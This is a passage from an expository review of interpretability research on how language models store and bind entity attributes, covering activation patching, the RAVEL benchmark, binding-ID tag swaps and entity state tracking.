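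Geva and colleagues then blocked the final token's attention to the subject in a window of middle-to-upper layers, which cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers cut the probability by 35–45%. They concluded that the model first gathers facts at the subject and that attention heads later extract the one that answers the question. They saw this pattern in about 70% of predictions.

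This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the count includes any related word, whether or not it gives a true fact about the subject. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok, so the list looks more like loose associations than stored answers. Second, the extracting heads often encode subject-attribute links in their own weights. Such a head could produce "Paris" from "France" rather than copy a "Paris" already in the representation.

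Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, showed that the name's state is usable before any question appears. They recorded the state at the final token of an ordinary question, which carries the request for an attribute, and inserted it into prompts that contain no question, such as "Given France,". For most kinds of fact, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B answered about as accurately as they did with the full question. Stored attributes would explain this result, but so would a shared variable that later layers look up.

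#### What later work changed

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the entity's tokens and the other in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. But early lookup does not occur in every model that also accepts images. When a LLaVA-style model is given a picture of the entity, only the later site is active, although Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use both.

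The part of the model that does the lookup also varies. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the effect is concentrated in early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in early attention blocks in models based on Qwen. It also found that the word after a name matters more when the name is a single token. The paper suggests that the model can gather facts over several positions in a long name, but continues gathering them at the next word when the name is short. "France" and "China" are typically single tokens, so a patch at the name may miss some of a country's stored attributes.

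*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten neighbouring layers together again pointed to the subject's tokens. But when the researchers disabled one layer at a time, only the first layer's attention block had a large effect (0.23), and no MLP block's effect exceeded about 0.03. The early layers retrieved the fact only by working together. If lookup is this gradual in other models too, no single layer separates patches that carry the entity from patches that carry its answers.

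### Several routes to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the model they studied most, Pythia-2.8b, does not rely on one extraction step. They measured how much each attention head adds to the score of each possible answer, and which words in the prompt that contribution comes from. Three kinds of head emerged:

- Subject heads draw on the name and output facts about it, whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the score of "basketball".
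- Relation heads draw on the question and raise many answers of the right type. For a capital, they raise many cities by about the same amounts whatever the country.
- Mixed heads draw on both and favour the correct answer.

MLP blocks also raise the scores of answers of the right type. Each contribution may be too weak or too unspecific to determine the answer alone, but they all raise the correct answer's score, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up. One subject head covered several facts about countries, including their currencies and cities.

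An invented example shows how such a model could respond to a China patch in a question about France's capital.

| Contribution to the score | Beijing | Chinese | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads, reading the patched name | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads, reading "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

"Beijing" becomes the model's top answer, although no component has combined the country with the question. If the prompt asks about language instead, the relation heads raise the scores of languages, and "Chinese" becomes the top answer. The same patch changes both answers, and the subject heads do the same thing each time.

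Chen and colleagues' arithmetic can detect this pattern, because subject heads that add the same amounts on both questions contribute nothing to the part specific to each question. They did find a specific part, so some component in their models must combine the entity with the question, as mixed heads do. Subject heads could also contribute to this part if the question affects how strongly they attend to the name, which Chughtai and colleagues sometimes observed.

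They used a small, hand-written set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute at a time

If the state at "Paris" contains stored attributes, such as the city's continent, a researcher should be able to replace one and leave the rest unchanged. If the state contained only the city's identity, and later layers worked out everything else from it, there would be no separate attribute to replace. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test this. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders, gives the example of an edit that makes a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

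The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B and facts that it usually got right. The donor prompt can be a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city", which asks for no attribute. The researchers replace only part of the state at the last token of "Paris" with the matching part from "Tokyo", then compute two scores:

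- Cause is how often the targeted attribute changes to the donor's.
- Iso (for isolation) is how often the other attributes stay the same.

The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of these two scores. Leaving the state untouched would score close to 50%, because it would preserve nearly all the other attributes and change almost none of the targeted ones. An edit that always changed every attribute together would also score about 50%. Only a score well above 50% shows that a method has separated the attributes.

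#### The methods and their scores

The methods differ in how they choose which part of the state to replace. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which states vary most, and the sparse autoencoder method uses the autoencoder's features. The probe method finds directions from which a classifier can predict the attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects individual numbers in the state, and distributed alignment search (DAS) selects directions. Both are trained on swaps with known correct answers. Their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train the edit to leave other attributes unchanged.

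| What the researchers replaced | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA directions | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe directions | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDBM | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These averages cover all five types of entity, and half of the methods do little or no better than leaving the state unchanged. Cities are easier, and their separate scores are more informative. The next table compares DAS and MDAS on cities held out from training.

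| City attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |

When training only rewards changing the country, the edit usually changes other attributes too. When training also rewards preserving them, the edit changes the country about two-thirds of the time and preserves the other attributes more than four-fifths of the time. An indivisible city variable could not produce that result. But the two scores are averages over different questions, so they don't show how often one edit changes the country and preserves all five other attributes of the same city.

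The language result is fragile, since MDAS changed the language only 20% of the time on new wordings. Li and colleagues' language edit mostly failed between languages. They argue that it had isolated the attribute only by discarding most of the distinctions between languages.

#### Country and language move together

Huang and colleagues found some pairs of attributes hard to separate. With all five methods that they trained on known attributes or answers, editing the country also tended to change the language, and the same happened with latitude and longitude. They could, however, separate language from continent.

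The model may work out a city's language from its country. In that case, the country is a shared variable that the model uses to answer questions about both the country and the language. RAVEL then counts this pattern as a failure, although Gurnee and colleagues counted the same pattern as a success in their France-to-China swap. Alternatively, the model may store both attributes in overlapping directions, perhaps because "China" and "Chinese" nearly always occur together in text. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

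For the country edit, Iso also varied with depth, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, while Cause was already fairly high at layer 8. One would expect this if the model starts with a single code for the city and gradually unpacks it into attributes. A patch would then carry something closer to the entity at layer 8 and something closer to its stored answers at layer 16.

### Later results on the benchmark

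*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, ran a version of the city test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, covering only country, continent and language. The edit should change the answers to half of the questions and leave the rest unchanged, and the score is the share of questions on which it does so. DAS again did best. At its best layer, it scored 85% for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language in Gemma, and 83%, 64% and 70% in Llama. Replacing the whole state scored 53–62%.

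Because the two halves are the same size, the total implies a minimum success rate for each. A perfect score on one half contributes only 50 points, so the 85% total for continent means the edit succeeded on at least 70% of each half. The 67% total for country guarantees only 34% on each half. The evidence that continent is separable is therefore much firmer than the evidence for country.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions to edit. On cities in Llama 3 8B, it scored 71% on Cause and 94% on Iso. MDAS, which edits only the last token of the name, scored 56% and 78%. HyperDAS chose more than one token 53% of the time, so MDAS may score lower partly because it searches for the attribute in too few tokens.

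A search this flexible could also insert an answer that the model's own state never contained. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in versions that could blend states from several tokens. These versions scored about 94% on occupations, but at least one failed entirely when it had to match tokens one to one, as the final method does. The researchers also tested a version whose network had to treat the two prompts alike, since a real attribute should be in the same place whether a researcher reads it or writes it. This version did about as well on cities (Cause 77%, Iso 91%), but its Cause score on verbs fell from 93% to 42%.

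*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, late 2026) introduced a method that learns from the model's own answers instead of a list of correct ones. It matched DAS on multiple-choice questions but did worse on RAVEL for every model and attribute measured. Muratore and Mathis attribute the gap on RAVEL to the model spreading its probability over many answers. They also note that more than one set of directions may pass a swap test, so a successful edit does not prove that the model divides its state that way.

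Failed edits are also hard to interpret. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested 50 concepts across four models and found that the effect of adding a concept direction depends heavily on the prompt. The effect was 84% smaller when the later layers were insensitive to the direction, and 95% smaller when the prompt made it hard to raise the probability of words for the concept, typically because they were very unlikely. An edit could therefore fail to change an attribute that is present. Likewise, a high Iso could mean that the answers to the other questions are hard to disturb rather than stored separately.

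### When an edited fact fails to spread

Evaluations of edited models bear on the same question by checking whether related facts change along with the edited one. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. For example, an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They found that leading editing methods failed to update related facts consistently.

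This suggests that models store facts separately, but it is weak evidence about whether those facts share a representation of the entity. Suppose an edit makes the model name Lyon as the capital of France. The model may use the same representation of France to answer questions about its capital and its language, but the edit changed only what the model looks up about France, not that representation. The model should therefore still answer "French" to the language question, whether it uses a shared representation or stores each attribute separately. Only facts that depend on the capital, such as the location of the parliament, should change, and they test whether the model infers one fact from another.

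The additive routes are another reason for caution, because an edit to one can leave the others intact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* handles a similar problem by applying its edits to the whole early block of layers, since no single MLP there had much effect.

Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. This baseline scored best on their benchmark. At least some of the failures therefore come from how the editing methods insert a fact, rather than from the model being unable to draw the consequences.

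### Results that favour one structure over the other

If a model stores an entity's attributes at its name, a researcher should be able to change one attribute there without changing the others. This should be impossible if the name carries an indivisible shared variable. RAVEL supports the stored-attributes hypothesis fairly well for a city's continent and less well for its country and language.

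The France-to-China swap is evidence that the patch carries the entity. If each readout drew on a stored answer (Paris, French or Europe) in its own direction, exchanging only the amounts of "France" and "China" would leave those answers unchanged. In most country trials, the answer changed.

Two explanations could reconcile that result with stored attributes. The directions for "France" and "Paris" could overlap, although the timing control on intermediate and answer swaps counts against this for two-step questions. Or the swap may have begun before the lookup was complete, so the model would have loaded China's attributes itself. Researchers could test this by starting the swap at successively later layers. If the readouts fetch stored answers, the swap should stop working once the lookup is finished, even if the final token has not yet taken anything from the name. If the readouts use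 the country itself, the swap should work until they have read the country.

The two sets of results need not conflict, since they come from different models and one concerns cities while the other concerns countries. A single state could also contain both an identity and looked-up facts, with some readouts using the identity and others using the facts. Using an invented entity whose attributes are given in the prompt largely removes the confound, because the model has no learned facts about that entity to look up.

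## Entities and attributes introduced in the prompt

A prompt such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." contains facts that the model cannot have learned in training. To answer a question about Bob, the model must track which city goes with which person, a link that researchers call binding. It can't store "Paris" at Alice's name, because the state there cannot reflect later words.

### How a tag can link a name to its attribute

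Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use tags, which they call binding IDs. Their main task uses prompts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. On their account, the model works in four steps:

1. It assigns tag 1 to the first pair and tag 2 to the second, whatever the names and countries are.
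2. At each name, it adds a vector for the tag to the vector for the name.
3. At each country, it adds a matching tag vector to the vector for the country.
4. When the question mentions Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and recalls that country's capital.

For the first pair, this gives

state at "Alice" = name(Alice) + s₁

state at "France" = country(France) + t₁

where s₁ and t₁ are the name's and the country's versions of tag 1. They are different vectors, but the model treats them as a match.

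Feng and Steinhardt first tested this in LLaMA-30B by replacing the states at a name or a country, in every layer, with those from a prompt about other people. They held the states at later names and countries fixed. Suppose the original prompt places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and the other prompt places Charlie in Japan's. If only France's state is replaced with Japan's, the model places Alice in Tokyo and still places Bob in Bangkok. If Alice's state is also replaced with Charlie's, the model places Charlie in Tokyo and shows no clear preference among cities when asked about Alice.

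Unlike replacing France with China, which also changes the capital, replacing only Alice's name with Charlie's leaves the country unchanged, because the model stores the country at another token. This also avoids the problem of stored attributes, since the state at Charlie's name contains no country for the patch to copy.

The model might pair names with countries by their order in the text instead of by a matching tag. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information that the model's attention uses, so that the two names appeared to trade places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later regardless of whom the question was about, so they treat it as a general bias and correct for it when computing accuracy.

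### Why swapping both tags restores the pairing

Feng and Steinhardt isolated the tag vectors so they could swap tags without changing names or countries. They averaged the differences between states from the first and second pairs over 500 samples. The names vary from prompt to prompt and average out, which leaves s₂ − s₁. Adding this vector to the first name's state and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags, and the same procedure works for the countries.

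The table shows which tag each word carries after a swap. Accuracy is the share of answers that fit the original text.

| Swapped tags | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Country that matches Alice | Accuracy, first name | Accuracy, second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | France | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Thailand | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Thailand | 0% | 1% |
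| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | France | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the pairing because the model uses a tag only to find its match. After the double swap, Alice and France both have tag 2, which links them as well as tag 1 did. The result also rules out general damage from the edits, since two damaging edits would not cancel out. Edits using random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

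The toy model of copies needs a different formula here. Let n be +1 if the names have their original tags and −1 if the researcher has swapped them, and let c be the same for the countries. The preference for the original answer is then

L = n × c

so changing either sign reverses the answer and changing both restores it. With two equally weighted backup copies, changing one would produce a tie and changing both would reverse the answer. The tags at the name and the country are duplicates in the sense that they encode the same label, but neither can stand in for the other. An edit at every position could swap all the tags at once, leave every answer unchanged, and so wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use them.

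#### How general the tags are

The edited pairings also support further reasoning. In one test, the prompt includes the statements that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, followed by the question of which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B answered correctly 73–79% of the time without an edit, 24–28% after one set of tags was swapped, and 71–77% after both were swapped.

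Tags also work outside the task they come from. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences estimated from another task. Accuracy was 80% with tags from prompts about food and 71% with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own tags. It was 30% when the differences were removed and not replaced, close to the 33% expected by chance.

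Multiple-choice questions were an exception. When a prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", the model Tulu-13B seemed to store each option's letter with its text. In a second prompt, the letters were swapped. Copying the states from the end of the word "Negative" and the following space in that prompt was enough to change the model's choice almost completely. The words and their order were the same in both prompts, so those states must have held the letter.

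### Tags that encode order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tag largely encodes order. They gave Llama 2 7B a list of seven objects and the boxes that held them, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one box contained. When they plotted the states of the box labels in the question, these lined up along a single direction in the order the boxes were listed, most clearly in the middle layers.

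Dai and colleagues then moved the state at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two steps changed it to "map", and later steps reached "string", "watch" and "meat". The step that should have produced "coat" gave "map" again. They suggest that such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so equal steps sometimes stay within a range or skip one. The question still names Box Z after the edit, but the model looks up a different box.

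*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how the model could use such a tag. One copy, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved. Another copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where the information is needed. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head copies the information to the later token. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies a group of attention heads in a Gemma model that help redirect retrieval from one bound item to another.

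#### Swapping tags on unseen entities

If a tag is independent of the entity, a vector estimated from some names should work on others. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this in small networks trained from scratch. The training sequences had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but used arbitrary tokens instead of names and adjectives.

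Researchers averaged the states at the final token over many questions about the first entity, and did the same for the second. To edit a question about the first entity, they subtracted the first average and added the second. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The edit made the network give the other entity's attribute every time, both in a transformer and in a network without attention.

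The edit's success depended on the training data. It worked 44% of the time when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens. A network trained on less varied data can learn another solution, so its correct answers do not show that it uses tags.

The experiment changes only the question's side of the match, which explains why a single edit is enough. But the first entity always belongs to the first pair, so the averages could encode the answer's location instead of an abstract label. Feng and Steinhardt's position test addresses that distinction in a pretrained model, whereas Li and Webb's networks are much smaller and trained for one task.

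### Several routes to the same answer

Order is less reliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and lists of up to 20 groups of related items. They found three ways in which a model can identify the answer to a question such as "What does Ann love?":

- The positional route uses the place of Ann's group in the list.
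- The lexical route uses the name "Ann" to find the group that contains it.
- The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which works only if that word is in the prompt.

On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the pairings between the donor and receiving prompts:

- Receiving prompt: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim.
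- Donor prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

The researchers copied the donor's state at the final token into the receiving prompt, just before the layer at which the model retrieves its answer. If the copied state refers to the second group, the model should answer "jam" in the receiving prompt. If it refers to Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it refers to pie, the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

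This version of the test puts different entities in different copies. One donor is enough because its references agree in the donor prompt but disagree in the receiving prompt.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional route alone largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. This is compatible with the earlier results on very short lists, where every pair is at or near one end.

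The other two routes are more precise, and which one matters depends on word order. Suppose the prompt says "Tim loves tea". If the question is "What does Tim love?", the answer comes last in its group, so the state at "tea" can include the name before it, and the lexical route is strong. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the state at "Tim" cannot include the later word "tea", so the model relies more on a pointer to "Tim".

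A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from a finished answer of "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a donor whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the receiving prompt. Patching just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier state must therefore have contained a pointer, which failed because "cod" was not in the receiving prompt.

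#### Measuring the overlap

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula for the score of each item in the list:

score = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the indicated place that widens towards the middle of the list. Each other term raises the score of only one item. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers after patching and compared the predicted probabilities with the model's own. A similarity of 1 means the two sets are identical. The columns show the answer's position within a group of three items.

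| Routes in the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

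In the main comparison, all three routes together average 0.95 and position alone averages 0.44. Much of that gap comes from requiring an exact position, since a blurred one does considerably better. The formula also predicts probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of references, which is easier than predicting the answer to a single prompt.

The three routes count as duplication because each can identify the same answer and all feed the same retrieval step, although one refers to a position in the list, one to a name and one to an answer. All three are in the vector at the final token, so replacing the whole vector would not reveal that there are several. Editing the order direction alone could fail in the middle of a long list because the name would still lead to the old answer.

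### Entities whose state changes

Facts can also change over the course of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that first list the contents of seven boxes and then give commands such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

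Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama-13B keeps a running record of every box and updates it after each command. Linear probes that predicted the location of every object from the state at the final token were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the prompt, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either, so the model seems to collect the relevant objects in parallel once the prompt specifies which box the question is about.

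The attention heads that link an object to its box largely differ between the "put" command and the original description, but both sets of heads pass on the object's place in the text along the same directions. Tang and colleagues chose directions that worked for one kind of statement and found that they worked about as well for the other. Different components can therefore use the same code, just as a common code across languages doesn't imply a single representation.

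#### Two removal tags, one of them unused

Probes could detect that the model had marked an object as removed at two places in the command, the object's name and the box's label. Tang and colleagues erased this information from one place at a time. Erasing it at the object's name often made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box's label had no effect, so a study that relied only on probes would have wrongly concluded that the model used both copies.

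The relevant tag is attached to the object, not to a particular box, so it should suppress the object in any box. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of error from this and tested each with 300 prompts. The table shows how often the model wrongly omitted the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the command removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
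| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the command removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| One command removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected 59–74% of the errors in the first two situations, but only 24% of CodeLlama's errors in the third, where the model also has to keep the commands in order. The removal tag resembles a shared variable because questions about different boxes all depend on it. The sharing causes mistakes here because the correct answer differs from box to box.

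#### Earlier evidence of state at the names

An older study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), found more information about entities' changing states where the entities are mentioned. It used BART and T5, whose encoders read the whole input in both directions. In one task, the text describes several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them.

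The researchers wrote two texts with the same opening description. One ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second. They took the model's states for the first text and replaced the ones at the second beaker's description with those from the other text. The combined states matched no text the model had read, but if they described the beakers' current contents, the model should have treated both beakers as empty.

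Replacing one object's representation changed that object's state and mostly preserved the other's. After the replacement, 75% of the next instructions T5 generated were suitable for two empty beakers, up from 38% and 29% with the two original sets of states. For BART, the figure was 58%, up from 20% and 16%.

Li and colleagues also compared probes at the first and last mention of each object in a text-based game. Probes at the last mention did slightly better, getting all facts right for 97.6% of entities in T5, compared with 95.9% at the first. The information was therefore available at both mentions, but the probes could not show which of them the model used. On a separate set, probing a different object's mentions lowered T5's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%, so the information wasn't confined to the object's own name either.

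These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues. BART and T5 can use later text to update the state at an early mention, which a model that reads from left to right cannot do. The researchers had also trained both models further on the two tasks.

### Does one tag serve several attributes?

Most binding experiments give each person one attribute. If a text gives Alice's home, job and age, the model could use one tag for Alice or a separate tag for each fact. A joint test would change the tag at Alice's name to Bob's once, then ask for Alice's home, job and age. The model should give Bob's answers to all three if it uses a single tag, whereas if it uses separate tags, it should be possible to change one answer without changing the others.

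Feng and Steinhardt studied statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". They swapped tags between names and hobbies, names and countries, and countries and hobbies, in both directions. Swapping one side reduced accuracy to 3% or less, and swapping both restored it to at least 99%. But each prompt held one of the three parts constant and asked about only one of the others, so the experiment did not test whether a single swap changes two answers together.

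The closest result to a joint test comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. They used texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by the same two facts about Jose. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found that the state at each attribute encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. The states form a grid:

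| | Birthplace (relation 1) | Home (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (entity 1) | Phoenix: (1, 1) | Perm: (1, 2) |
| Jose (entity 2) | Austin: (2, 1) | Berlin: (2, 2) |

The two numbers lie along different directions, and two to five directions are enough to recover both almost perfectly. The researchers queried the grid by giving the model an example and asking it to continue the pattern: Sean goes with Perm, so what goes with Jose? According to the researchers, the model takes relation 2 from Perm and entity 2 from Jose, combines them at the final token, and looks for the attribute with the matching pair of numbers.

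They tested this by shifting one number at a time. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" or the entity number at "Jose" lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the new cell. Disturbing the states along random directions had little effect on accuracy.

A second test suggests that the entity number can spread from one attribute to another. The text places a CEO in Canada, and a later sentence that doesn't mention the CEO states that the person living in Canada is female. Dai and colleagues could still read the CEO's number from the state at "female". Their method identified the right person in 94–95% of cases, whether or not the pairing fitted a stereotype.

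These findings support the view that the model uses one entity tag for several attributes, combined with a second tag for the kind of fact. They don't test the attributes jointly, because the reported steering effects are averages over single questions. Positions in the grid also depend on meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings have similar positions.

If the account is right, the effect of changing a tag should depend on where a researcher changes it. Changing Jose's tag where a question mentions him should redirect questions about both his birthplace and his home. Changing the copy of the tag at "Berlin" should affect only questions about his home, because "Austin" carries its own copy. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a consistent result for prompts that give each of two objects a real colour and a colour in a painting. The model rereads the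 binding from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a fixed slot.

### A shared tag is not shared content

When one tag serves several attributes, a single edit can change several answers, as the France-to-China swap did. But the model uses the tag only to find information about Alice, and the information itself ("Paris", her job and her age) remains at three other tokens. If several answers change together after a tag swap, that is evidence that the attributes share a tag, but not that the model has a single representation of her.

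A researcher can test what a state carries by moving it to a prompt with different facts. Suppose that in the donor text Bob comes second and lives in Rome, while in the receiving text Dan comes second and lives in Madrid, and Bob comes third and lives in Oslo. After the move, the model should produce "Madrid" if the state carries only the order tag, "Rome" if it carries the answer, and "Oslo" if it refers to Bob by name.

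Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use a formalism that keeps address and content apart. They call the content a filler and its place in a structure a role. In the example, "Paris" is a filler and "the first person's home" is its role. Simply adding the vectors works when each pair has its own token, but fails when one vector has to hold several pairs:

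Paris + role 1 + Rome + role 2 = Rome + role 1 + Paris + role 2

The two sides describe opposite pairings, yet the sums are equal. A tensor product avoids this by multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives a table for each pair. The state is the sum of these tables:

state = Paris ⊗ role 1 + Rome ⊗ role 2

If role 1 is (1, 0) and role 2 is (0, 1), the first column of the table is Paris and the second is Rome. Multiplying the table by role 1 returns Paris. More generally, the model can recover each filler as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

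Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the state at the full stop. The structure explained more than 60% of the variation in three language models. A single vector may therefore hold several fillers, each with its own role. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes separate slots for the current entity and an earlier one. Replacing the whole vector would change both the addresses and the contents, so either could be the reason the answer changed.

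## Swaps that change some answers and leave others alone

When one edit changes every answer, the model may have a single representation or several that changed together. An edit that changes only some answers helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a researcher replaces the representation of Spanish with that of French inside a model that has just read a Spanish text. If the model then calls the text French but continues it in Spanish, its writing must use information about the language that the edit did not change. The changed answer serves as a control because it shows that the edit was strong enough to have an effect.

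An unchanged answer may still depend partly on the edited copies. In the toy model of copies, the top answer stays the same whenever the edited copies carry less than half of its weight. A split between changed and unchanged answers shows that there is another source, but not where it is or whether both sources derive from an earlier one.

### Naming a language and writing in it

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude several tasks on each of a set of short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the lens directions for two languages, as they had for France and China. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

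| Task | Without the swap | With French swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

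Across eight passages, the first four answers followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" was among the strongest lens words about equally often in every kind of task, so reading the model's states would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

The France-to-China questions about capital, language, continent and currency all ask the model to state a fact, as do the tasks here whose answers changed with the swap. The fact that the France-to-China answers changed together is therefore no evidence about other ways a model might use a country, such as choosing the language or spelling of a text.

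#### What the swap left in place

Gurnee and colleagues applied the language swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's Spanish words and the model's representations of them were unchanged. The model could have continued in Spanish because writing relies on something outside the lens directions, or because it used the same "Spanish" direction at the passage's tokens. The answers about authors and currencies could also have drawn on the passage, but they followed the swap, so they must rely mainly on the question's tokens or on later states that take their content from those tokens.

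Extending the swap to the passage would distinguish between the two explanations. If the model then continued in French, writing and reporting would use the same representation at different positions. If it still continued in Spanish, writing would have to rely on something else, such as the words themselves or a representation of the language that the lens does not detect.

A related experiment suggests that the model does have such representations for some properties of a text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This strongly activated the lens direction for "python", but it hardly changed the reading of a probe that they had trained to recognise real Python after removing the lens directions from it. They tested four such properties, with 24 texts for each. The instruction raised the lens measure by several standard deviations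 in most cases and moved the probe by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. The two representations can therefore disagree, but the researchers only measured them, so the experiment doesn't show which one the model uses when it writes.

The result for detecting a French sentence is weaker than that for continuing the passage. If the question's tokens already held some "French" from the inserted sentence, the swap would have turned it into "Spanish", and "Yes" would still be the right answer because a French passage with one Spanish sentence also switches language.

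Eight passages is also a small sample. A swap that truly worked 31% of the time would still change none of the eight continuations in about one experiment out of twenty.

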